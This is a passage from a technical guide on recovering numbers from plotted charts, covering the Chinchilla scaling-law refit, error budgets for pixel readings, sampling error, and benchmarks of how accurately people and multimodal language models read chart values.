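For example, this method gives the model sizes for the two circles listed earlier. On the vertical axis, a factor of ten spans 97.418 units, and the top edge of the plot, at 413.53, represents 100 billion parameters. The first circle is 113.76 units below that edge, so its model has 10^(11 − 113.76/97.418), or about 6.8 billion, parameters. The second circle's model has about 3.0 billion.

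Loss was harder to recover because the plot shows it only as colour. A colour scale beside the plot runs from 2.00 to 5.00. The scale is logarithmic, so the loss halfway along is √(2 × 5) = 3.16, not 3.5. The script went down the scale pixel by pixel, listing each colour with the loss calculated for that height. It then looked up each circle's colour in this list to find its loss.

The scale has only 256 colours, which Besiroglu and colleagues say limits the precision of the loss values to about 0.01. The colours divide a 2.5-fold range into equal ratios, so each covers about 0.36%, or 0.007 at a loss of 2 and 0.018 at a loss of 5. The positions in the same file have many more digits, so the colours were the least precise part of the data.

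The same method works for a heat map in a system card if the card shows the colour scale and each colour appears only once on that scale. The fill colour in the file is the best one to use, because transparency or overlapping marks can change the colour on the screen, and JPEG compression can change it again.

### How the refit differed

The script recovered 245 points, well short of the more than 400 runs that DeepMind reported. Besiroglu and colleagues left five of them out of the main fit. These were large models with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. The remaining 240 gave noticeably different coefficients:

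| Coefficient | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The differences in E and β are each statistically significant. B is five times as large in the refit, but the data determine it too loosely for that difference to be significant on its own.

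DeepMind's coefficients imply that a model should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both the ratio used for Chinchilla and the results of the paper's other two methods. The refit implies about 20, which is consistent with all three. Including the five outliers raises the refit's ratio to 25.6.

Rounding caused part of the gap between the two fits. DeepMind's paper gives β as 0.28, but a comment in its LaTeX source gives 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, using 0.28 makes the B/D^β term about 13% too large. A quoted value can therefore be too coarse for a reader's calculation. Restoring the missing digits closed most of the gap, but DeepMind's coefficients still fitted the points significantly worse.

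The published confidence intervals were also suspiciously narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455, only 0.001 wide, for the exponent a = β/(α + β), which determines how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.018 from their 240 points, so an 80% interval would be 2 × 1.28 × 0.018, or about 0.05, wide, which is about 50 times the width Hoffmann and colleagues reported.

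Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs. An interval 50 times narrower therefore takes 50² = 2,500 times as many runs, and 240 × 2,500 is 600,000. DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. (Epoch's paper prints the multiplication as 240 × 2,116, which is only about 508,000, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

After the first version of Epoch's paper appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the DeepMind paper, explained that the team had averaged the fitting errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. An average over 400 runs is 400 times smaller than the sum, so the optimizer, which adjusts the coefficients step by step, met its stopping condition too early.

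The coefficients also barely moved from their starting values each time the team refitted the formula to a random resample of the runs to estimate the uncertainty. The results therefore agreed closely, which made the intervals far too narrow.

Borgeaud's explanation is stronger evidence than the statistical tests. Epoch's researchers had only some of the runs and read the losses from colours, so a sceptic could have blamed the poor fit on the extraction. By then many people had relied on the original coefficients. In a web summary of the paper, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) mention studies of running costs and carbon footprints, and several pieces of Epoch's own research, as work that used them.

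### A dispute over one line

Shape of Code repeated the extraction directly from the PDF. The compute values agreed with Epoch's to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10%. The blogger reported the difference as an error by Epoch.

The plot's vertical axis has labels but no tick marks. Epoch's researchers had assumed the middle of each label was level with its value, which meant estimating the height of the text. The blogger distrusted that estimate and instead calibrated on the top edge of the plot, at 100 billion parameters, and a dashed line beside the label for 40 billion.

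Besiroglu replied that the dashed line was really at 39.5 or 39.6 billion, judging by published figures for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. The blogger then checked the neighbouring plot, which has model size on its horizontal axis, and found the line at 39.554 billion. Epoch's positions for the 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion labels are evenly spaced, and on that scale the dashed line also falls at 39.55 billion.

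The 10% discrepancy therefore came from the blogger's calibration, and Epoch's sizes need no correction. The post's refit, in which A is 370 instead of 482, is unreliable because it uses the blogger's "corrected" sizes.

A 1.1% error in the value of one reference line caused all this. The two reference lines were only 39 units apart, while the label for 100 million is 292 units below the top edge. Over that distance, the error grew to almost 9%.

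Both sides had nearly the same coordinates but disagreed about what one line represented. Exact coordinates can't resolve this disagreement, because the file doesn't record which value a gridline marks or which model a circle belongs to. The blogger noticed that Epoch's labels didn't fit the 40 billion line and concluded that the labels were wrong. But the four labels were consistent with one another, so the mistake was more likely in the line.

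### What later work did with the data

The refit did not change DeepMind's practical advice, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that the advice still holds when the original analysis is perturbed in various ways. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) lists both sets of coefficients as a basis for synthetic training data.

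*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) used 123 of the recovered runs to test how far such formulas can be trusted beyond the range of the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for coefficients that fit at least as well as those from the usual procedure, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run. Across four datasets, including the Chinchilla runs, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted would be needed to reach a given loss. Epoch's coefficients describe the plotted models well, but they aren't a reliable way to predict the loss of a far larger one.

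Epoch's method has also worked on another developer's chart. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it to extract the training runs from a figure in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. Repeating Meta's fit on the extracted points gave 0.5368 for the exponent that relates training tokens to compute, which rounds to the 0.537 in Meta's report.

They used the extracted points to test the second of DeepMind's three fitting methods. It overestimated the best number of training tokens for the largest Llama 3 model by about 60% compared with fitting the full loss formula. They estimate that following the second method would waste 6.5% of the training compute, worth about $1.4 million.

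## Working out how large the reading error can be

A digitized score needs an error bound, U, the largest reading error that the reader's assumptions allow. If two models' bars read 78.3% and 78.0%, the first model clearly scored higher when U is 0.05 percentage points, but either could have scored higher when U is 1 point. The reader finds U by estimating how many pixels each measured position could be off by and converting those pixels into percentage points.

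### Where the errors come from

In a raster image, the sharp top of a bar has to fall on the boundary between two rows of pixels, so it can be up to half a pixel from its true position. Taylor and Kuyatt (1994) explain how to turn such a limit into a standard deviation in *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results*, a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If an error is known only to lie between −a and +a, they treat every value in that range as equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of a/√3. For a limit of half a pixel, the standard deviation is 0.29 pixels.

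The same limit applies to calibration points on sharp gridlines, but readers often place these points less accurately than the limit allows. *LinePilot Digitizer* (2026) lists small ticks, overlapping lines and low resolution as reasons people get different results from the same chart. Clicking the same tick many times shows how much the placement varies.

Plotting software often softens edges. If the top of a bar falls partway through a row of pixels, the software mixes the bar's colour with the background in that row, so a row with 40% of the bar's colour suggests that the bar covers 40% of it. If the blur covers several rows, the reader should measure its middle and take half its width as the limit of the error, which is 2 pixels for an edge blurred over four rows. When values near the middle are more likely than values near the ends, NIST divides the limit by √6 instead of √3, which gives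 0.8 pixels here.

The value of a thick line is also at the middle of its thickness, but on a steep curve a horizontal error adds to the vertical error. If the curve rises 3 pixels for every pixel across, a horizontal error of half a pixel adds 1.5 pixels to the vertical error. *EasyNData* (2007), which describes an early digitizing program, tests the program on a steep line for this reason. At one point on the line, the program gave 5.480, while the original value was 5.506.

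Shrinking an image to half its height doubles the number of points that each pixel represents. Enlarging it afterwards doesn't restore the lost detail, so when an image is enlarged to twice its size, the old error limit of half a pixel becomes one new pixel. JPEG compression leaves faint ripples beside sharp edges, which can hide the exact row where a bar ends.

The effect of compression is hard to calculate, but the reader can easily test it by drawing a similar chart from known values, saving it at the same size and quality, and digitizing it. *A High-Quality Thermoelectric Material Database with Self-Consistent ZT Filtering* (2025) reports such a test with random points in a 3 by 3.5 inch figure. The average error was below 0.5% of the highest value, and the largest error was below 1%. *Meta-Analytic Methodology for Basic Research* describes a similar test that also varied marker size.

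Developers may also round their scores before drawing the chart. If they round to whole percentages, each bar can be up to 0.5 points away from the unrounded score. Anyone who wants the unrounded score has to add this difference to U, although it isn't a reading error, because the reader may recover the plotted value perfectly. The rounding remains even when the values are extracted from a vector file. In *Vector graphics extraction and analysis of electrical resistance data in Nature*, Hamlin (2022) compared a vector figure with its source data. The original resistance values came in steps of 0.00045, and the extracted ones in slightly coarser steps of 0.00053, because the coordinates had been rounded again in the file.

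### Random errors, shared errors and blunders

The half-pixel error at the top of a bar is random, so it may raise one model's score and lower the next. A misplaced calibration point affects every score on the chart. *Profile Likelihood and Baseline Sensitivity Diagnostics for Digitized Radiation Sensor Decay Datasets* warns that neighbouring digitized points may have correlated errors for this reason. Measuring to the outside of each bar's outline also raises every bar's reading by the same amount.

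A blunder is a mistake such as measuring the wrong model's bar. In *Effect estimates can be accurately calculated with data digitally extracted from interrupted time series graphs* (Turner, Korevaar and colleagues, 2023), four people read 43 graphs in WebPlotDigitizer. Some of them measured the wrong series, missed points or assigned two values to the same month. The scale came out wrong on two graphs because the axis didn't include every time point (January was missing from one and zero from the other).

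Blunders can be of any size, so U can't cover them. The third tick, the count of marks and the overlay are the checks against them.

If some of the true values are available, a regression can separate a constant shift from a scale error. Turner and colleagues regressed the extracted values on the original ones. Perfect readings would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. In one graph, a reader's dates were all about half a time unit late, which gave an intercept of 0.56. Another reader's dates started out right and drifted further off along the axis, which gave a slope of 1.08. A reader of a system card can do the same with any bars that have printed values.

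### The error of a single reading

Suppose the calibration points are L pixels apart and the mark lies at a fraction f of the distance from the lower one to the upper one. The reader's position for the mark is off by e pixels, and the positions for the lower and upper calibration points are off by e0 and e1. The reader then calculates the fraction as

(fL + e − e0)/(L + e1 − e0)

Subtracting the true fraction f leaves

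[e − (1 − f)e0 − f·e1]/(L + e1 − e0)

The bottom of this expression is very close to L. With half-pixel errors and L = 500, replacing it with L changes the result by at most 0.2% of the error itself. The reading error in pixels is therefore

e − (1 − f)e0 − f·e1

An error in locating the mark always counts in full. An error in locating the lower calibration point counts in full for a mark at that point, half for a mark midway between the two points, and not at all for a mark at the upper point. The reverse is true of an error in the upper point.

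If the three errors are independent and each has standard deviation s, the variance of the reading is

s²[1 + (1 − f)² + f²]

The variance of a reading is 2s² at either calibration point and 1.5s² halfway between them. With s = 0.29 pixels, the standard deviation is between 0.35 and 0.41 pixels.

For the bound, the reader assumes that all three errors are as large as possible and push in the same direction. If each position is within half a pixel, the total is

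0.5[1 + (1 − f) + f] = 1 pixel

The f cancels, so the error is at most one pixel anywhere between the calibration points. On an axis that runs from 0 to 100% over 500 pixels, U is 100/500 = 0.2 percentage points. On a logarithmic axis, a one-pixel error is a fixed percentage of the value.

Beyond the upper calibration point, the bound grows to f pixels. For a bar at 95% on the invented chart, the bound is 2.75 pixels if the reader calibrates on the 40% and 60% gridlines, but only 1 pixel if the reader uses the 20% and 100% gridlines.

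With a vector file, the marks are usually so precise that calibration causes most of the error. In *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, Sun and Xiao (2026) prove an error bound made up of half the spacing of the stored coordinates plus a calibration error. The calibration error comes mainly from rounded tick labels (a gridline labeled 33% may stand for 33.3%), and they estimate it at a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of the axis range. On the invented chart, whose axis spans 80 points, that would be 0.008 to 0.08 points.

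The reader can then list the errors for a particular bar in an error budget. This one is for Model A in the raster version of the invented chart, where one row is 0.14 points:

| Source | Limit in rows | Limit in points | Same for every bar? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top of the bar | 0.5 | 0.07 | No |
| Calibration points, half a row each | 0.5 | 0.07 | Partly, depends on height |
| Outline 3 to 5 pixels wide, taken as 4 | 0.5 | 0.07 | Yes |
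| Scores rounded to 0.1 points before drawing | 0.35 | 0.05 | No |

The first three limits add up to a U of 0.21 points. Rounding raises the total to 0.26 points, so the unrounded score is between 57.9% and 58.4%.

The errors are unlikely to all reach their limits in the same direction. To estimate the typical error, NIST's *Combined Standard Uncertainty* recommends squaring the standard deviations, adding the squares and taking the square root, with extra terms for correlated errors. Here the result is 0.07 points. This combined standard deviation describes the reading's probable accuracy better than the bound does, though the bound is better for ruling a value out.

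### Why a truncated axis is easier to measure

If the axis runs from 60% to 100% over the same 500 pixels, each pixel represents 0.08 points instead of 0.2, and U falls to 0.08.

Truncating the axis also exaggerates the gap between bars, as in the invented chart. If two models score 70% and 80%, the second bar is 14% taller than the first on the full axis but twice as tall on the truncated one.

Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019) studied this effect in *Truncating the Y-Axis*. In their first experiment, people saw bar charts and line charts whose axes started at 0, 25% or 50%, and rated how different the values were or how quickly they were changing. Truncation made differences seem larger, even when the chart explicitly showed that the axis didn't start at zero. The paper also reproduces a television chart that shows a tax rate rising by 4.6 percentage points, with the second bar six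 times as tall as the first.

A reader who converts positions into values avoids this problem and keeps the extra precision. Liu, Rich and Hanley (2014) make the same point about medical charts in *Recovering the raw data behind a non-parametric survival curve*. On a 480-pixel axis from 0 to 1, one pixel represents about 0.002. If the survival rate never falls below 0.9, most of that axis is empty, so they suggest plotting the death rate from 0 to 0.1 instead, which they say would make the values accurate to within 0.0005.

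### Differences between two bars

Readers often care more about the gap between two models than about either score. If the bars are at fractions f1 and f2 of the calibrated distance, and the errors at their tops are ea and eb, subtracting one reading error from the other gives

ea − eb + (f1 − f2)(e0 − e1)

The calibration errors now count only in proportion to the gap between the bars. The variance of the difference is

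s²[2 + 2(f1 − f2)²]

For bars at 70% and 80% on the full axis, the variance of the difference between the two readings is 2.02s². Treating the readings as independent would give 3.26s². If each measured position is within half a pixel of the true one, the error in the difference is at most 1 + |f1 − f2| pixels, which here is 1.1 pixels, or 0.22 points. Adding the separate bounds for the two readings would give 0.4 points.

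Taking the difference between two bars helps more when the calibration is poor. Suppose the reader places the 100% calibration point 3 pixels too high. They will then read the 70% bar 0.42 points too low and the 80% bar 0.48 points too low, but the difference will be off by only 0.06 points. An error that shifts every bar equally, such as a misjudged outline, cancels out.

This only works for bars on the same chart with the same calibration. Bars in two different system cards have separate calibration errors, so their bounds have to be added in full.

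An error bar's length is also a difference between two positions, so the reader can often measure it more reliably than the values at its ends.

### Ratios and fitted slopes

Claims such as "half as often" depend on a ratio. If R = v1/v2, a small error in R is approximately

(error in v1 − R × error in v2)/v2

Dividing by v2 makes the error large when v2 is small. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time against one model and 0.5% of the time against another. On the full axis, the bars are 5 and 2.5 pixels tall. With half-pixel errors in the two tops and the zero line, the ratio could be anywhere between 1.4 and 3.3. For scores of 80% and 40%, the same errors give a ratio between 1.99 and 2.01.

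The thermoelectric database had this problem because its calculations use the reciprocals of digitized values. The digitized values were off by less than 1% of the highest value, but the reciprocals of values near zero were off by up to 8%. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues estimate the number of patients still in a study by dividing about 2,000 units by a step of half a unit. Even with coordinates rounded to two decimal places, the estimate has a relative standard deviation of 0.84%.

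If the axis starts at zero and the reader calibrates there, the ratio of two scores equals the ratio of their heights, so a scale error from misplacing the upper calibration point cancels. On a truncated axis, the reader has to convert both heights into scores before dividing, and a scale error doesn't cancel completely. A constant shift cancels when the reader subtracts one score from the other.

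A fitted slope uses more points. Suppose a reader fits a straight line to scores v at dates t by least squares, which minimises the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. If each score has an independent reading error with standard deviation sv, the standard deviation of the slope is

sv/√Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average date and Σ means a sum over the points. Take five models released six months apart, with scores on the full 500-pixel axis. The sum is 144 + 36 + 0 + 36 + 144 = 360, and a random error of 0.29 pixels is 0.058 points. The slope then has a standard deviation of 0.058/√360 = 0.003 points per month, or 0.04 points per year.

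A constant shift in all the scores moves the line up or down without changing its slope. A 1% scale error changes the slope by 1%, but this error cancels if the reader divides one slope by another from the same chart, as Anthropic did with its capability scores.

Errors in the dates behave differently, because random horizontal errors make the fitted line too flat on average. The expected slope shrinks by a factor of

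variance of the true dates/(variance of the true dates + variance of the date errors)

In the example, the dates have a variance of 72 square months, so errors with a standard deviation of a quarter of a month would flatten the slope by less than 0.1%. The effect can be much larger in other data. Madison, Pintar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Letter to the Editor Concerning "Simultaneous, Single-Particle Measurements of Size and Loading..."* that errors in the measured sizes of nanoparticles could have biased another team's results in this way. For AI models, the reader can usually look up the release date and avoid the problem.

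Turner and colleagues found that fairly careless reading of graphs did not change the fitted trends much. Depending on the reader, between 4 and 15 of the 43 graphs had date errors of at least half a time period. Yet no estimate from the extracted data fell outside the confidence interval calculated from the original data. This is partly because their model numbered the points in order and didn't use the extracted dates.

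### What repeated readings can detect

The standard deviation of ten measurements of the same bar estimates the random error in clicking. Averaging the ten readings reduces that error by a factor of √10, or about three. But if the reader calibrates only once, all ten readings contain the same calibration error, so they may agree to within a tenth of a pixel and still be off by a whole pixel.

Agreement between repeated readings can also be misleading when an edge is very sharp. The reader may click the same row boundary every time and get a standard deviation of zero, but the edge in the image can still be half a pixel from its true position. The half-pixel limit should stay in the error budget however closely the readings agree.

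Madison and colleagues didn't have the data behind five histograms of particle sizes, so they digitized the charts and estimated the errors in the scale and the bars separately. For each axis, they measured the distance between two tick marks at least 30 times, which put the uncertainty of the vertical scale at 0.16% to 0.24%. They then clicked repeatedly along the zero line to estimate the error in a single bar's height, which was between 0.08 and 0.75 particles, depending on the chart.

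They combined these errors in 25,000 simulations for each histogram. Each simulation drew one scale error, which applied to every bar, and a separate error for each bar. For a system card, the formulas above are usually enough, but a simulation is useful when the calculation is too complicated for them.

To include calibration in the repeats, the reader should place the calibration points again each time, preferably on different gridlines. Having a second person repeat the reading is even better, since one person may always click slightly too high. Neither precaution helps if both people misread the same axis label or make the same wrong assumption about the outline.

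Printed values are the best check for a shared error. *Crack width and crack spacing in reinforced and prestressed concrete elements* describes a database whose compilers checked readings from 24 graphs against published tables by taking the ratio of the two values. An average ratio that differs from 1 suggests a shared error, and the spread of the ratios shows the random error. For crack widths, the average was 0.994 and the relative spread was 2.6%.

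### Reading error and sampling error

A system card's scores would be uncertain even if the reader recovered them perfectly. A test contains a limited number of tasks, and the model might have scored higher or lower on a different set of similar tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population and recommends reporting the number of tasks and the standard error with every score. For a test with n independent tasks that a model either passes or fails, the standard error of a score p is

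√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, the standard error from sampling is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. On the full 500-pixel axis, the reading error has a standard deviation of 0.07 points. The sampling error is about 70 times as large, so combining the two as NIST recommends still gives 4.9 points.

| 60% on a test of 100 tasks | Percentage points |
| --- | --- |
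| Standard deviation of the reading | 0.07 |
| Largest reading error, U | 0.2 |
| Standard error from sampling | 4.9 |
| Approximate 95% interval from sampling | ±9.6 |

The sampling error is also much larger than the reading error in the slope example. If each of the five scores came from 100 tasks and had a standard error of about 5 points, the slope would have a standard error of about 3 points per year, compared with 0.04 from reading the chart. Sampling error is smaller on larger tests, but it usually still exceeds the reading error. On CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks, Mythos Preview's score of 0.83 has a standard error of about 1 point.

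The standard formula is unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that tests with fewer than a few hundred questions should not use intervals based on the central limit theorem, which assume that average scores follow a bell curve. One of its examples has only 20 questions, and a model that got them all right would have a standard error of zero, even though it could still fail other questions. With 100 questions, the approximation is reasonable for a score of 60%, but for 98% the usual 95% interval extends to 100.7%. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 93.0% to 99.4%.

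Readers should report the reading error and the sampling error separately because they matter for different purposes. The reading error limits how accurately someone can recover the number the developer plotted. The sampling error is irrelevant when checking whether a bar matches a figure in the text, since both numbers describe the same test run. But it usually matters far more than the reading error when judging whether one model is really better than another.

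*Bayesian Two-Process Weibull Modelling of PCL-Blend-PEG Coating Degradation in Simulated Body Fluid* keeps reading error separate from experimental error. It gives a reading uncertainty of about 0.3 percentage points for digitized markers and 0.5 where markers overlap. The source had no table of experimental standard deviations, but the study didn't substitute the reading uncertainty for them. That would have made the experiment look far more precise than anyone had shown it to be.

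In a small or blurry chart, the reading error can be as large as the sampling error. If the axis from 0 to 100% is only 100 pixels tall and each position may be off by 2 pixels, U is 4 points. For a test of 100 tasks, an error that large makes it worth looking for a better copy of the chart.

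## How accurate people, software and language models have been in tests

An error budget assumes that the reader measures the right mark and places each point within about half a pixel. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly on graphs from psychology and medicine. More recently, they have given similar tasks to language models that accept images.

### People using digitizing programs

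Many of the tests come from psychologists who follow one person's behaviour over time and usually publish a graph without a table. In a test of WebPlotDigitizer, two coders extracted 3,596 points from 168 data series in 36 such graphs. The two coders' readings agreed closely and did well on a validity check.

Aydin and Yassikaya (2021), in *Validity and Reliability Analysis of the PlotDigitizer Software Program for Data Extraction*, tested PlotDigitizer with 6,846 points. They found almost perfect correlations between coders and between repeated readings by the same coder. They also used the digitized values to recalculate 23 effect sizes (measures of how much a treatment changed behaviour) that the original articles had reported. They describe PlotDigitizer as free and able to run on outdated systems, so they may have tested the older Java program rather than the current web version.

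### Why a correlation near 1 is weak evidence

A correlation coefficient measures how closely readings plotted against the true values fit a straight line. It is exactly 1 whenever the points lie on a rising line, even if every reading is two percentage points too high or 5% above the true value. A misjudged outline or a misplaced calibration point causes errors of this kind.

The correlation also depends on how spread out the true scores are. If the errors are random and unrelated to the scores, it is approximately

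√(variance of the true scores/(variance of the true scores + variance of the errors))

Suppose a reader's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation between the readings and the true scores is 0.997. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation falls to 0.83, although the reader is just as accurate.

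Combining graphs with different scales has a similar effect. Two research teams separately digitized the same set of behaviour graphs, and their results had a correlation of 0.9998, but some graphs had much larger numbers than others. When calculated within each person's data, the correlation was about 0.997, which is still very good.

The concordance correlation coefficient is a better measure because it also falls when the readings are shifted or stretched. If r is the ordinary correlation, and the true values and readings have means m1 and m2 and standard deviations s1 and s2, it equals

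2r·s1·s2/(s1² + s2² + (m1 − m2)²)

A constant error of two points lowers the agreement coefficient to 0.82 when the scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, but only to 0.997 when the standard deviation is 25. To know how far off a score could be, a reader still needs the error in points or as a percentage.

### Errors as percentages

Turner and colleagues cite a test in which 15 people read two small scatter plots, each with fewer than ten points. Their readings differed from the original data by 0.3% to 8.92%, even though a measure of agreement between the readers was above 0.95.

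The test in *Meta-Analytic Methodology for Basic Research* used 319 points with known values. Errors ranged from −2.00% to 1.37% and averaged 0.00%, with a 95% interval of ±0.02%. The average was zero because high and low readings cancelled out, but the width of the interval implies that individual errors had a standard deviation of about 0.2%. Marker size made no difference.

In *Contextualizing the biological relevance of standardized high‐resolution respirometry to assess mitochondrial function*, the researchers used WebPlotDigitizer to read 80 values from figures in their own earlier papers and compared the readings with their data. The average error was 0.85%, and the squared correlation was 0.9998. However, the 95% interval for the slope, 0.9926 to 0.9987, excludes 1, so the readings probably had a small error in scale that did not show up in the correlation.

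The four people in the study by Turner and colleagues read heights much more accurately than dates. For each person, the median constant shift was at most 0.3% of the range of the data, and the median slope was between 0.996 and 0.999. One of them recorded an average time of just under four minutes per graph. Each person missed points in between one and seven of the 43 graphs. Most of these graphs showed a line without markers. In another graph, one value was above the top of the axis, so nobody could have read it.

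The largest recent check is part of *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test for language models. It started with 1,205 questions about figures in biology preprints whose source data was available. Four people used WebPlotDigitizer to read the value needed to answer each question. In at least 1,074 cases (89%), the reading was within 2% of the value computed from the source data. The other 131 needed review, some because the computed value was wrong or the figure was unclear, so the human error rate was below 11%.

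### How far these results apply to system cards

Clicks on system-card charts should be about as accurate as those in the study by Turner and colleagues. They worked from JPEG snapshots of PDF pages, and only 60% of their graphs had distinct data points. Many system-card charts are sharper than those snapshots.

Percentage errors are harder to apply to other charts because they depend on the height of the bar. An error of 0.85% is about 0.7 points for a score of 80% but only 0.03 points for a score of 3.3%. On a 0–100% axis that is 500 pixels tall, 0.03 points is about a seventh of a pixel. A one-pixel error on the shorter bar would be 6% of its value.

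Assigning marks to the right model in a system card is probably harder than assigning them to the right line in a behaviour graph. A behaviour graph often has one or two black lines, while a grouped bar chart may show several models in similar colours. Error bars are harder to read than bar heights. In another study cited by Turner and colleagues, six people read 36 data points from 26 bar charts and two scatter plots. Concordance with the original data was above 0.99 for the main values and above 0.92 for their standard errors.

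A few misread points hardly affect a trend fitted to 40 points, the median number in Turner and colleagues' graphs, but someone who needs a single block rate from a system card has no other points to offset a mistake. Turner and colleagues think one reader is enough for most graphs and recommend several when the data points aren't marked. A second reader is worth the few extra minutes when a safety result depends on one bar.

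The two readers should save their values separately before discussing any differences. *Efficacy of Epimedii Folium and related preparations in experimental osteoporosis*, a 2026 review, took 116 of its 374 comparisons from graphs. It could not report how well its readers agreed because their separate readings were not available.

### Language models that estimate by looking

The easiest way to use a language model is to upload the chart and ask for a table. Dr. Drang tried this with Claude and ChatGPT before measuring his 29-point chart by hand. ChatGPT failed even after several corrections. Claude's table included a date that wasn't in the chart and assigned the last seven values to the wrong dates.

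After Dr. Drang corrected those mistakes, Claude's values were within about 0.2 of his own, with an average difference of 0.06, on data that ran from about −3.2 to 4.3. Claude gave values to one decimal place, so rounding alone could explain differences of up to 0.05, but 14 of the 29 were larger. Dr. Drang saw no consistent bias, although Claude's values in his table were slightly low overall, with 19 too low and seven too high.

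Larger tests show the same contrast between getting the layout right and getting the numbers right. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a table with the correct rows and columns for 194 of 200 charts. On 50 other charts, its average error was 1.3% when the values were printed beside the marks and 7.2% when they were not. A model can therefore look very accurate on labeled charts by copying the labels.

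For the main test, He and colleagues collected 3,600 charts without value labels and gave each model an empty table to fill in. They divided each error by the largest value in the chart, so a small bar could not produce an enormous percentage. The average errors for three chart types were:

| Model | Bar charts | Line charts | Scatter plots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.78% | 4.35% | 2.63% |
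| GLM-4.5V | 3.83% | 5.56% | 4.79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.53% | 6.43% | 5.77% |
| Model trained by He and colleagues | 5.66% | 7.93% | 0.85% |

If the tallest bar is at 90%, an average error of 3.78% is 3.4 percentage points. The models often gave wrong values for bars of zero height and the bars after them, especially in grouped and stacked charts. This matters for charts of difficult safety tests, in which a weaker model may score zero. Errors also tended to grow towards the end of a table.

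These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues published results for sixteen models on 1,119 of their questions, each about one value in a figure. Of these questions, 38% were about bar charts, 24% about volcano plots (a kind of scatter plot common in genetics) and 16% about other scatter plots. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the value from the source data, or within 2% in a stricter version.

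| Model | Correct within 5% | Correct within 2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 77.9% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.1% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 47.0% | 29.3% |

Even the best model was less often within 2% than the people using WebPlotDigitizer were, although the researchers had already removed questions with unclear figures or unreliable answers. The test also favoured large, uncrowded marks, so crowded charts may be harder. On the other hand, the models saw whole figures with several panels, shrunk to at most 1,600 pixels on the longer side, so cropping a system-card chart before uploading it may help.

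A common mistake was to answer with the nearest labeled tick. One bar had a value of 4.99 and extended well past the last label, 4, but eight of the sixteen models answered exactly 4. If many values in a model's table match the axis labels, the model may have made this mistake.

The 5% tolerance in these tests is generous for high scores. For a bar at 80%, any answer from 76% to 84% counts as correct. *ChartAgent* (2025) lists about ten earlier benchmarks and models that use this tolerance, so it is the usual standard in chart-reading research. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) uses 2% because people's estimates from unlabeled charts were consistently that close. Even 2% allows an error of 1.6 points on the 80% bar, which is several times the error bound for a careful measurement on a large, sharp chart.

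Scores are much lower on Chartography, a benchmark from the data vendor Surge AI, where the best model was again GPT-5.6 Sol, with 45%. Surge has a commercial interest in showing where models fail. Its questions also need professional knowledge and several steps, and many concern specialised charts such as wind roses and flow diagrams, so the score is little evidence of how well models read bar charts. Its grading is more careful than a fixed percentage tolerance, because an expert sets an acceptable range for each question, such as 100 to 101 cm for a height read from a child growth chart. Surge also found that when models reasoned for longer, they often kept an incorrect first reading instead of correcting it.

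### Language models that measure pixels

A language model that can run code can find the pixel rows of the gridlines and bar tops and calculate the values from them rather than estimate. A person does the same with a digitizing program.

Zhang and colleagues tested this approach with Claude Code, a program that lets Claude work with files and run commands. Using Claude Sonnet 5, it answered 500 questions from the papers' text and figures, measuring pixel positions directly in most runs. It was within 5% on 90.0% of the questions, and the median error among those answers was 0.39%, or about 0.3 points for a score of 80%. Each question took an average of 139 seconds and cost 41 cents, compared with about one cent for GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates by eye.

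Sonnet 5 had scored 74.4% on the figures without tools. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the agent also had the paper's text, differently worded questions and images at another resolution. But there is good reason to expect measuring to help. *Benchmark It Yourself (BIY)* (Palmeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 counted the clusters correctly in 97% of scatter plots after seeing several examples, but placed only 17% of the cluster centres within 10 pixels of their true positions. On the invented chart of Models A, B and C, a 10-pixel error would be 1.4 percentage points.

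Even when running code, the agent gave answers outside the 5% tolerance on 50 of the 500 questions. When it had the source tables instead of the figures, it missed only 13, so most of the failures came from reading the figures rather than misunderstanding the questions.

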